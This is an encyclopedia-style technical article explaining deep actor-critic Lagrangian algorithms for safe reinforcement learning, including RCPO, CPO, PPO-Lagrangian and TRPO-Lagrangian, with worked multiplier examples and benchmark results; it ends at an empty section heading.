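# Deep actor-critic Lagrangian algorithms for safe reinforcement learning and their empirical record

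## Constrained reinforcement learning, multipliers and cost critics

Deep actor-critic Lagrangian algorithms are safe reinforcement learning methods that train a neural network to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a second quantity, the cost, under a limit set by the designer. The cost may measure collisions, falls or time spent above a speed limit. Each algorithm modifies an ordinary reinforcement learning method by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a weight called the Lagrange multiplier, from the objective. During training, the algorithm raises this weight while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Borkar (2005) proposed and analyzed an early algorithm of this kind in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*. Versions built on deep networks followed from 2018.

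### A robot, a cost and a limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy π is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Here the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Often this sum is discounted, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. J_R(π) is the average return of policy π.

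A good example is the task in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, 2019), in which a simulated robot drives across a plane to a goal circle. Each time it arrives, the goal moves somewhere else. Other circles are hazards. The robot can drive through them, but every time step inside one adds 1 to the cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit, d, is 25. A robot that stays in a hazard for 25 steps therefore uses up the whole allowance, although people sometimes loosely describe the limit as 25 entries into hazards per episode. The simulator changes the layout at the start of every episode, so the robot cannot rely on a single memorized path.

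The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) If J_C(π) is the expected cost of an episode under policy π, the task is to

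maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the constraint is feasible. Ray and colleagues rank every infeasible policy below every feasible one. They justify using a limit by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which a lower cost makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A robot that averages 5 hazard steps therefore gets no extra credit for safety over one that averages 24, if both meet the limit.

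The limit of 25 applies to the undiscounted sum of costs, but theoretical treatments often discount the cost as they do the reward. If the robot spreads its 25 hazard steps evenly over the episode, its discounted cost with γ = 0.99 is only about 2.5, so discounted costs cannot be compared directly with the limit.

### Why a fixed penalty is hard to choose

Ray and colleagues argue against replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty, where the agent trains on reward minus w times cost, because nobody can tell before running the algorithm which w will produce a desired level of safety. If w is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if w is too large, the agent may not learn anything.

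Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the robot has only two ways of driving. The direct way earns 130 points per episode at a cost of 60, and the detour earns 30 at a cost of 10. Under a penalty w, the two are worth 130 − 60w and 30 − 10w, which are equal at w = 2. If w is lower, the robot drives directly and exceeds the cost limit of 25; if w is higher, it takes the detour and leaves 15 of the limit unused. The best policy within the limit drives directly in 30 percent of episodes and takes the detour in the rest, for an expected cost of exactly 25 and an expected return of 60. No fixed penalty singles out that policy, because at w = 2 every mixture scores the same. Even to find w = 2, the designer would have to know the return and cost of both ways of driving, which is most of what training was supposed to discover.

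Measurements on real benchmarks agree. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with 25 different fixed weights, from 0.1 to 10, on eight tasks with ten runs each. The weight that brought the cost to a given limit varied from task to task, and within a task it varied with the limit. Even a weight picked with the finished sweep in hand could miss badly. On a task in which a robot drives in circles, the weight they chose for a limit of 25 gave an average cost of 4.75. (The return hardly suffered: 45.2, against 46.1 for the best method that kept to the limit.)

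### The Lagrangian and the multiplier step

The Lagrangian method lets the weight vary. It replaces the constrained problem with

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

This is the same problem because, for a fixed policy π, the inner minimum depends on whether π is feasible. If the policy's cost exceeds d, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ lowers the expression without bound. If the policy is feasible, λ = 0 attains the minimum, which is J_R(π). The outer maximization therefore selects the feasible policy with the highest return.

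Algorithms work in the other order, improving the policy for a given λ and then adjusting λ. In the two-way example, the best policy for a given λ achieves the larger of 130 − 35λ and 30 + 15λ, once the term λd = 25λ is restored. That value is 95 at λ = 1, 75 at λ = 3, and reaches its minimum of 60 at λ = 2, which is the return of the best feasible mixture. Spoor and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Paternain and others that the two orders agree for constrained reinforcement learning in general, a property called a zero duality gap in optimization theory. The proof applies to exact solutions and doesn't show that a neural network can find one.

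The multiplier moves by a simple rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. The violation, J_C − d, sets both the direction and the length of the step. With the settings of Spoor and colleagues, a starting λ of 1 and η = 0.035, and a robot that always switches at once to whichever way of driving scores better, three steps run as follows.

| Step | λ before | Score of direct way (130 − 60λ) | Score of detour (30 − 10λ) | Robot's choice | Cost | λ after |
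|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 70 | 20 | direct | 60 | 2.225 |
| 2 | 2.225 | −3.5 | 7.75 | detour | 10 | 1.700 |
| 3 | 1.700 | 28 | 13 | direct | 60 | 2.925 |

In the first step the violation is 35, so λ rises by 0.035 × 35 = 1.225. In the second step the cost is 15 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.525. The outer maximum with zero keeps λ from eventually turning negative when the cost stays low for long. With a negative λ, the objective would reward the robot for driving through hazards.

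If the run continues, λ keeps swinging around 2. Each rise is 1.225 and each fall is 0.525, so over a long run the robot must drive directly in 30 percent of the steps, which gives an average cost of 25. The method finds the right mixture only as an average over time, because the policy at any one moment has a cost of either 60 or 10. A real network changes gradually and can learn intermediate ways of driving, which softens the swings. But λ still adds up past violations, so it stays high for a while after the cost has come down. To damp the swings, the PID Lagrangian, a later refinement, also responds to the current size of the violation and its rate of change.

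### Actors, critics and what a cost critic adds

The multiplier sets how much cost matters overall, but it does not identify which actions to change. An episode contains a thousand actions, and its total return combines the effects of all of them. Actor-critic methods therefore train two kinds of network. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts future return. Training alternates between fitting the critic to the current policy and improving the policy according to the critic, without completing either step.

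*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definitions of value and advantage. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy chooses every action. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the first action is a and the policy chooses the rest. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behavior in that state. A critic can learn these values before an episode ends. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, training can move Q(s, a) toward r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's next action. Because this target includes another estimate, an error in one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

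A cost critic estimates expected future cost in the same way that a reward critic estimates expected future reward. Suppose a robot at the edge of a hazard has an expected remaining cost of 20, and driving through would raise this to 26. Driving through then has a cost advantage of 6. It also saves time, which gives it a reward advantage of 9. The algorithm combines the two as A_R − λA_C. At λ = 1 the result is 3, so training makes driving through more likely. At λ = 2 the result is −3, so training makes it less likely. Without a cost critic, the algorithm could detect that an episode exceeded its cost limit but would have little information about where in the episode this happened.

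A single critic can be trained on reward minus λ times cost, as in reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), but its target then changes whenever λ does. With separate reward and cost critics, a new λ takes effect as soon as the advantages are combined. In either design, a critic that underestimates cost causes the actor to be penalized too little for hazardous actions.

### Five base algorithms

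Almost every method in this literature builds on one of five reinforcement learning algorithms, none of which originally had a cost constraint. Some of the five are on-policy, meaning they learn only from data the current policy has just collected, and the others are off-policy, meaning they also reuse stored data from earlier policies.

TRPO, introduced in the 2015 paper that supplied the definitions above, is on-policy. Each update seeks the largest improvement predicted by the estimated advantages, while limiting the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the old and new action probabilities. Computing this step requires relatively heavy computation.

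PPO is also on-policy, and is simpler than TRPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) replaced TRPO's cap on the policy update with clipping: once an action's probability has moved more than a set amount, such as 20 percent, in the direction its advantage favors, moving it further does not improve the objective. Clipping allows several passes over the same batch of data. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as approximating TRPO's trust region without the second-order computation. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and a version with no limit on the update averaged −0.39.

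*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG, an off-policy algorithm. It pairs a Q critic with an actor that outputs one definite action per state, and trains both on random samples from a replay buffer, a large store of past transitions. Slowly updated copies of both networks, called target networks, supply the values that the critic is trained to match.

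TD3 is off-policy, like DDPG, and modifies it in three ways. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) found in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that DDPG's critic overestimates returns. TD3 trains two critics and learns from the lower value, updates the actor once for every two critic updates, and adds a little noise to the actions in the critic's targets. Using the lower value guards against overestimating reward, but a cost critic would need the higher value to guard against underestimating cost.

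SAC, the last of the five, is off-policy, and its actor samples actions from a probability distribution. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) adds the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring while it learns the task. A weight called the temperature sets how much the entropy counts.

The choice between the two groups affects safety as well as speed. Ray and colleagues point out that an algorithm without a replay buffer must keep running into hazards to keep learning about them. An off-policy algorithm can learn from the same accident many times. But its buffer also holds costs from earlier policies, so the average cost in the buffer is a poor indicator of whether the current policy is feasible.

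### Why the multiplier should move slowly

The critics, the actor and the multiplier now change at the same time, and each depends on the others. The usual approach is to update the critics fastest and the multiplier slowest. The critics evaluate the current policy, so if it changes faster than they can learn, the actor follows a gradient that belongs to an older policy. The multiplier is updated using the policy's cost, which is informative only when the policy has had time to respond to the last change in λ. Borkar analyzed his algorithm using multiple timescales, which let him treat slower quantities as fixed when analyzing a faster one, and faster quantities as already settled when analyzing a slower one. *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation* (Bhatnagar, 2010) extended the approach from tables of values to approximate value functions and to several constraints.

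Experiments with deep networks give some support to at least the faster half of this ordering, in which the critic learns faster than the actor. Fujimoto and colleagues varied how quickly the critic's targets moved on a simulated hopping robot. With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged similarly at every speed, but when the policy learned from those estimates at the same time, fast-moving targets made them diverge. TD3 therefore updates its actor less often than its critic. Lillicrap and colleagues note that nonlinear networks remove the guarantee of convergence, so the theory itself does not carry over. Practice is also looser than the theory prescribes, and Spoor and colleagues, for example, give the actor and critic the same learning rate. In the two-way example, η = 0.035 is clearly too fast, because a single step carries λ across the point where the best behavior changes.

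### A constraint on averages

The constraint J_C ≤ d is weaker than the word "safe" suggests. It bounds the expected total cost of an episode, so the mixed policy in the example satisfies it even though three in ten episodes cost 60, more than twice the limit. It also sets no separate limit on the cost of any single step. A designer who needs a stricter guarantee can use a different constraint within the same framework. Ray and colleagues list a bound on the probability of a high-cost episode, a bound on the average cost of the worst episodes, and a separate bound for each state. The basic versions of the algorithms use the expectation.

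The constraint also does not hold throughout training, because the multiplier rises only in response to violations. In the table above, the robot's first policy has a cost of 60. In theory, long training with suitably small steps leads to a feasible policy in the limit, but this result does not cover the policies along the way. Ray and colleagues therefore report both the cost of the final policy and the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the total number of time steps. A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode met the limit of 25. A run can end with a feasible policy and still have a cost rate well above 0.025.

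The cost can also still be above the limit when training ends. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO on a later version of the goal-and-hazard task with a cost limit of d = 25 and averaged the cost over the last 5 percent of each of ten runs. The average was 25.5 with the plain multiplier step, 25.5 with a fixed weight chosen from their sweep, and 30.8 with a PID update in a single untuned setting. All three exceed the limit, though the first two only slightly. They describe Lagrangian methods as "not strict constraint enforcers by design" and ask whether practitioners should train against a tighter limit than they need.

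## Reward constrained policy optimization, 2018

### The 2017 comparison with CPO

In 2017 the evidence from deep networks was against learned multipliers. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm called CPO and compared it with a learned-multiplier method on simulated robots. CPO also has a multiplier, but it solves for a new one at every policy update instead of adjusting the last. Each update approximates return and cost as linear around the current policy, then takes the step with the largest predicted gain in return that keeps predicted cost within the limit and the KL divergence between the old and new policies at or below 0.01. If no step that small can meet the cost limit, CPO takes one that only reduces cost.

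The multiplier method, which Achiam and colleagues call primal-dual optimization, keeps λ from one update to the next and adjusts it by the usual multiplier step. They gave it CPO's trust-region step and line search, so the two methods differed only in how they obtained λ. In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs cost outside a narrow strip across the middle. In the Gather tasks, it collects apples and avoids bombs. They tested a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a simple humanoid on Circle only.

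CPO brought the cost to the limit quickly and held it there, almost exactly at the limit for the point mass. The primal-dual runs usually satisfied the constraint by the end but often over- or undercorrected along the way. On Ant-Circle, the cost stayed near the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. The cost then spiked because λ could not rise fast enough. On the point-mass tasks, a starting λ of 1,000 kept the cost down but substantially reduced return. Achiam and colleagues concluded that CPO was generally better at enforcing constraints, without sacrificing return.

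The comparison treated the policy step fairly but was less thorough in tuning the multiplier's learning rate. Achiam and colleagues tried rates of 0.001 and 0.01 and reported results with 0.01 for every task, although the cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. On the Gather tasks, an apple earns 10 points of reward and a bomb adds 1 to the constraint cost. A policy that averages one bomb over the limit raises the multiplier λ by 0.01 per update, so a bomb takes 1,000 updates to count as much as an apple.

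CPO's theoretical guarantee is also loose. It allows the cost after an update to exceed the limit by up to √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where δ is the cap on KL divergence and ε is the largest absolute value, across states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With the experiments' settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the permitted excess is about 5,600 times ε, while the limits were 10 or less. The case for CPO therefore depended on the training curves. Two years later, Achiam's own benchmark with Ray and Amodei reversed the ranking.

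### One critic for reward and penalty

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) kept the slowly updated Lagrange multiplier and changed how the penalty reaches the actor. The method was meant to handle constraints that CPO doesn't cover, such as a limit on a robot's average motor torque over an episode.

Average torque is hard for a critic to learn because it has no Bellman equation, the relation between one state's value and the next that a critic learns from. A torque of 0.5 on one step adds 0.05 to the average of a ten-step episode and 0.0005 to that of a thousand-step episode, and the robot's current state may not show how long the episode will last. The older approach was to wait for the episode to end and penalize every action in it for the whole violation, which is correct on average but very noisy.

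RCPO instead charges each action for its own cost as it occurs, through a penalized reward:

r̂ = r − λc.

A single critic, V̂, learns the discounted sum of this quantity. For a fixed policy and multiplier, V̂ equals V_R − λV_C, the ordinary value minus λ times the discounted future cost. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, and the algorithm records the reward r, the cost c and the next state s′.
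2. It computes a target, r − λc + γV̂(s′).
3. It moves the critic's estimate V̂(s) toward that target.
4. It makes the action more likely if the target exceeds V̂(s), and less likely if it falls short.
5. When an episode ends, it measures the original constraint, such as average torque, and takes the usual multiplier step.

(The paper's algorithm template has the current state in step 2, which must be a misprint, since the convergence proof uses the next state.) Step 5 does not use the critic, so even if an error in V̂ distorts the actor's updates, the multiplier still responds to the actual costs of the sampled episodes.

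The theory makes the usual requirement that the critic learn fastest and the multiplier slowest. The robot experiments used learning rates of 0.00015 for the critic, 0.0003 for the actor and 0.0000005 for the multiplier. The multiplier's rate is 600 times smaller than the actor's, as required, but the critic's rate is half the actor's, the reverse of the required order. The grid-world experiment has the same reversal. This may have done no harm, because learning rates are only a rough measure of how fast two networks change.

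### What the convergence theorem assumes

The critic penalizes a discounted sum while the constraint applies to an average, and the two can differ a lot in size. The multiplier λ compensates for this, so the penalty only has to push the policy in the right direction. If the discounted penalty is too mild, measured torque stays above the limit and λ keeps rising until the penalty is strong enough to reduce it.

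Theorem 2 of the paper assumes that every local minimum of the discounted penalty is a feasible policy. Under that condition, and with suitably shrinking learning rates, RCPO converges with probability 1 to a feasible policy. If the policy stayed infeasible, λ would grow without bound and the reward would become negligible beside the penalty. Training would then minimize only the penalty and reach a local minimum, which is feasible by assumption. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a robot that can always reduce its torque to zero. Zero torque minimizes both the discounted penalty and the average penalty, so the condition holds if gradient descent can reach zero torque from any starting policy.

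The condition can fail even in a simple case. Suppose a robot can either hold an awkward posture at 30 percent torque forever, or spend 50 steps at full torque getting up and then stand at 10 percent. Over 1,000 steps, getting up averages 14.5 percent torque and holding the posture averages 30, so only getting up meets a 25 percent limit. With γ = 0.99, though, the discounted sum of torque is about 30 for holding the posture and 46 for getting up. The penalty is therefore smaller for the choice that violates the limit, and increasing λ widens the difference.

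Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a feasible policy, which need not earn a good return. For example, a robot that stands still at zero torque would meet the guarantee. The learning rates in the proof shrink toward zero, but in the robot experiments each decay step scaled the multiplier's learning rate by 1 − 10⁻⁹, so it stayed practically constant over a million steps.

### The Mars rover and the torque limit

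Tessler and colleagues first tested RCPO on a small grid, in which a rover travels from the top left corner to the top right. Hitting a rock ends the episode. The rover moves at random 5% of the time, so shorter paths, which pass more rocks, are riskier. The constraint caps the probability of crashing at 0.01 in one experiment and 0.5 in the other. The base algorithm was A2C, a simple on-policy actor-critic method.

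This experiment compared RCPO with an older method that also learns the multiplier but computes the penalty from whole episodes, without a critic for it. RCPO learned faster and varied less at both thresholds. The comparison is the paper's cleanest evidence for the penalized critic because both methods adapted λ. However, it covers only one small grid, and the paper reports the results as learning curves, without a table of numbers.

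The larger experiment used PPO on six simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine, with average torque limited to 25 percent and a million steps of training. It compared the method with four fixed values of λ. Each cell below shows the average torque followed by the reward.

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 37.4%, 65.1 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
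| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 28.4%, 3198.9 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 31.4%, 1768.2 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 14.3%, 329.4 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.1%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 40.8%, 2462.3 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 35.9%, 1233.5 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

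Tessler and colleagues say that RCPO found a feasible or nearly feasible policy on every task, and that it beat the feasible fixed weights on every task except Walker2d. RCPO ended slightly above the torque limit on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, a fixed weight of 0.1 earned more reward than RCPO, 823.5 against 591.6, with about half the torque. Ordinary PPO with no penalty earned more than five times RCPO's reward there, and its torque of 24.6 percent was within the limit.

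RCPO's clear successes are on Swimmer and Humanoid. On Swimmer, the only feasible fixed weight had a reward of 11.7, compared with 72.7 for RCPO. On Humanoid, no fixed weight was feasible. On Ant, RCPO's reward was only about 2 percent higher than that of the fixed weight λ = 0.1, and RCPO left ten percentage points of the torque allowance unused.

The grid of fixed weights is also very coarse. When the weight rises from 0.00001 to 0.1, a factor of 10,000, the HalfCheetah agent goes from running hard at 40.8 percent torque to earning no reward. Some weight in between might well have matched RCPO. The table does support the weaker claim that nobody could have guessed that weight beforehand. It doesn't compare RCPO with CPO, because Tessler and colleagues left CPO out as unsuited to constraints on averages.

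### A reproduction and its discrepancies

The published settings are hard to reconcile with these results. λ starts at 0 and, according to the paper's detailed algorithm, changes once per episode, which is 1,000 times in a million steps of HalfCheetah. Even if torque stayed at its unpenalized 37.8 percent throughout, λ would only reach about 0.00006. A fixed weight of 0.00001 did not reduce torque at all, and a weight six times as large is still so small that it should not have reduced torque to 26.7 percent. Presumably the code rescaled the reward or the torque, or updated λ much more often.

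ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 reproduction of the HalfCheetah experiment, had the same problem of scale. In its version of PPO, a fixed λ of 1.0 still gave a reward of about 1,500 at 39 percent torque, whereas in the original a λ of 0.1 had stopped the robot from earning any reward. The reproduction therefore needed a much higher learning rate for the multiplier, higher than the policy's, although the theorem requires it to be lower. It still reached comparable results. The post suggests that PPO's clipping weakened the penalty, but Tessler and colleagues also used PPO, so a difference in reward scaling seems a more likely explanation.

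The post's printed code has another oddity. Its multiplier update subtracts the current λ from the measured torque instead of subtracting the limit. If the training run used that line, λ would have drifted toward the average torque regardless of the limit. The post is weak support for RCPO because it covers only one robot and its code may contain a bug, but it does show how much the behavior of λ depends on implementation details that papers seldom report.

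### When the multiplier moves

The single critic needs no extra network and works with any algorithm that accepts a reward, which is partly why later authors applied the idea to the DDPG family. The drawback is that V̂ combines reward and cost using the value λ had at the time V̂ was learned.

In the earlier example of the robot at the edge of a hazard, raising λ from 1 to 2 should immediately lower the combined advantage of driving through from 3 to −3. But the new λ applies only to the cost of the steps just observed. Cost further ahead enters through V̂(s′), which still reflects λ = 1. If most of the extra cost lies ahead, the actor keeps learning to drive through until the critic adjusts to the new λ. This lag is harmful because λ rises when the policy exceeds its cost limit. Separate reward and cost critics avoid the lag.

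RCPO updates λ so slowly that V̂ is never far out of date. This reintroduces a problem that Achiam and colleagues had seen on Ant-Circle, where a slow multiplier could not adjust quickly enough when the robot suddenly learned to run.

Separate critics solve only part of the problem, because the actor also has to adapt when the multipliers change. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a small example in which the multipliers rise and fall, and the policy switches back and forth with them. After each switch, a primal-dual method has to relearn the best policy for the new multiplier, which lengthens the periods of violation. As with the two ways of driving, behavior was optimal only on average over the run.

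### What libraries now call RCPO

The algorithm called "RCPO" in a current library is probably different from the one Tessler and colleagues tested. They ran RCPO on A2C and PPO, which are both first-order methods, but *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of the open-source safe-learning library OmniSafe, lists it as a second-order method alongside TRPO and CPO. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the library adds multipliers to TRPO, PPO, natural policy gradient (a close relative of TRPO without the line search) and three off-policy algorithms. Among the on-policy algorithms, only the multiplier version of natural policy gradient has no entry under its own name, so "RCPO" is almost certainly that version.

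OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian trains separate reward and cost critics. Its RCPO probably does the same, in which case it lacks the feature that distinguished the 2018 algorithm. The multiplier update can also differ. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of another library, SafePO, describes updating the multiplier with Adam. Adam divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient magnitudes, so λ no longer moves in proportion to the violation.

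OmniSafe's implementation of RCPO performs about as well as the library's similar algorithms. On 14 tasks with a cost limit of 25 and ten million training steps, RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian each kept average cost within the limit on eight, compared with seven for TRPO-Lagrangian and six for CPO. RCPO's eight included all six tasks with a speed limit but only two of the eight navigation tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than RCPO on ten of the 14 tasks. On the basic task of driving a point robot to goals among hazards, for example, RCPO had a return of 15.3 and a cost of 30.6, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 18.5 and a cost of 23.0.

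Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, tested SafePO's RCPO under a much harsher condition, a cost limit of zero. Over five seeds and 20 million steps, its average returns were −0.57 and −0.6 on two object-pushing tasks and roughly zero and 0.29 on two goal-driving tasks, with average costs between 6 and 19. Their own method had returns of 0.43, 0.53, 2.4 and 2.1 on the same tasks, with costs between 8 and 18. On one of the driving tasks, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had identical returns and costs as printed, which is consistent with the view that the two are now nearly the same algorithm.

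However, a limit of zero is a poor test of any learned multiplier. Wagner and colleagues point out that the violation can then never be negative, so λ can only rise, and the outcome depends heavily on λ's initial value.

By 2026 RCPO was often available as a baseline but was seldom the main subject of study. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, includes RCPO among its 14 safe-learning baselines. Its main safety experiments used PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and three other algorithms, but not RCPO.

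## How PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian work

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian keep RCPO's learned multiplier but, in their usual form, train separate critics for reward and cost. Ray and colleagues built both in 2019 as baselines for Safety Gym, the benchmark that contains the goal-and-hazard task. The code changes are relatively small, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Someone with a working PPO program has to add a cost critic, a multiplier and a line that combines two advantages. But each addition involves choices, and these differ among the main code libraries.

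### One training iteration

Both algorithms repeat the loop below, in which π is the policy, V_R and V_C are the reward and cost critics, and d is the cost limit.

```
initialize π, V_R, V_C and λ
repeat until training ends:
    run π for a fixed number of steps, recording rewards and costs
    J_C ← average over episodes of the total cost of each episode
    λ   ← multiplier update using J_C − d, never below 0
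    A_R ← reward advantages, from recorded rewards and V_R
    A_C ← cost advantages, from recorded costs and V_C
    A   ← (A_R − λ·A_C) / (1 + λ)
    if PPO:   several passes of clipped gradient steps on π, using A
    if TRPO:  one step on π, using A, within the KL limit
    refit V_R to the recorded rewards and V_C to the recorded costs
```

For the two simpler Safety Gym robots, Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 time steps, or 30 full episodes, per iteration. They trained for ten million steps, so if λ changes once per iteration, it changes only about 333 times in the whole run.

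The policy is updated far more often than the multiplier λ. With 20,000 environment steps per iteration, as in an example from OmniSafe, and the minibatches of 64 listed in SafePO's documentation, one pass over the data takes about 312 gradient steps. This difference in frequency keeps the multiplier slower than the policy, even though SafePO uses a higher learning rate for λ (0.035) than for the actor (0.0003).

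The critics here predict only the value of a state, so the algorithm has to work out the advantage of each action from what happened next. For cost, it first computes the one-step surprise:

δ_t = c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t).

Suppose the cost critic predicts 4.0 for the current state. The robot then incurs a cost of 1 and reaches a state with a prediction of 3.8. With γ = 0.99, the surprise is 1 + 3.76 − 4.0 = 0.76, so the step turned out 0.76 worse than the critic expected. The cost advantage adds up this surprise and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

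A_C = δ_t + γκδ_{t+1} + (γκ)²δ_{t+2} + …

This method is called generalized advantage estimation. Libraries usually call κ "lambda", although it is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. With SafePO's values of γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95, the weights halve about every 11 steps. The estimate relies on recorded costs for the near future and mostly on the critic for anything beyond that. Reward advantages come from the same calculation, using r and V_R.

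In the earlier example, driving through the edge of a hazard had a reward advantage of 9 and a cost advantage of 6. At λ = 2 the combined advantage is (9 − 12)/3 = −1, so PPO makes driving through less likely. If ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A),

where the clip function holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If the robot drove through half the time before the update, the action has no further effect on the objective once that share is down to 40 percent.

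The λ update can come before or after the policy update. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian code updates λ first, as in the loop above, while the library's written guide puts the λ update second. When the policy is updated first, it uses a λ that predates the newest batch. This hardly matters when λ changes by a few hundredths per iteration, but it would matter for a multiplier that can change sharply between iterations.

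### What dividing by 1 + λ does

Dividing the objective by 1 + λ keeps its size steady as λ grows. For a given λ, this doesn't change which policy is best, because it multiplies the whole objective by a positive constant. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) introduce the division in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* because a large λ can otherwise cause overly large policy updates and destabilize learning.

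Dividing by 1 + λ gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. At λ = 1 the weights are equal, and at λ = 9 cost has 90 percent of the weight. In the hazard example with λ = 100, the action's advantage would be 9 − 600 = −591 before the division and about −5.9 after it, close to the −6 it would have if only cost counted.

The division has no effect on TRPO-Lagrangian, because TRPO scales every step to fit its KL limit, which cancels any constant factor. PPO implementations commonly train the actor with Adam, which also largely cancels a constant factor. The division matters more in PPO when λ jumps, because Adam's running measure of gradient size takes time to adjust. It also keeps the objective in proportion to other terms, such as a bonus for random actions, whose weights do not depend on λ.

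### Measured cost and predicted cost

As in RCPO, the multiplier update uses only the measured cost of the recorded episodes. The cost critic's predictions affect λ only indirectly, by changing the policy and therefore the measured cost of the next episodes.

This separation corrects some errors in the critic. If the critic halves every cost advantage, the policy at first receives half the penalty it should. The measured cost stays above the limit, so λ keeps rising, and once λ has doubled, the product λA_C returns to its correct size. This correction may be slow, and the policy exceeds the limit in the meantime. Raising λ can't fix a critic that ranks actions in the wrong order of cost. If the critic gives a safe detour a higher cost advantage than driving through a hazard, a larger λ pushes the robot further toward the hazard.

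The measured cost is noisy. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, for example, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5, so λ can move the wrong way when the true cost is near the limit. RCPO's discounting problem also remains, because the cost critic normally discounts future costs and a larger λ can't restore the relative importance of distant ones.

### The first multiplier step: 0.876 or 0.036

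SafePO's documentation gives a small worked example, with an average episodic cost of 50, a limit of 25, a starting λ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. Under the usual multiplier step, the new value is

0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876.

The library does not take that step, because it updates λ with Adam. On the first update Adam has seen only one gradient, and dividing it by its own size leaves 1, so λ moves by the learning rate itself:

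0.001 + 0.035 = 0.036.

Adam's first update to λ would be the same for a cost of 26 as for a cost of 500. If the cost stays at 50, λ reaches 0.876 after 25 iterations.

Cost has 47 percent of the weight in the combined advantage when λ = 0.876, but only about 3 percent when λ = 0.036. At the lower value, a robot whose cost is twice the limit still trains almost entirely for reward.

Adam also reacts late when the cost comes down. Suppose that after the first update the cost falls to 20, which is 5 under the limit, and stays there. The plain rule immediately lowers λ from 0.876 to 0.701. With Adam's standard settings, λ rises to 0.054, because Adam averages recent gradients, which still include the earlier violation. λ rises for three iterations at the new cost before it starts to fall.

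The comments in OmniSafe's code give the updated multiplier as λ + η(J_C − d), but the code computes the loss −λ(J_C − d) and passes it to the optimizer chosen in the user's settings. The formula therefore holds only if that optimizer is plain gradient descent, and readers can infer little from a learning rate of 0.035 unless the paper also names the optimizer. In the example of the two ways of driving, one plain gradient descent step at this rate took λ past its critical value of 2, while Adam would need 58 iterations to reach 2 from 0.001.

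### How the TRPO version differs from CPO

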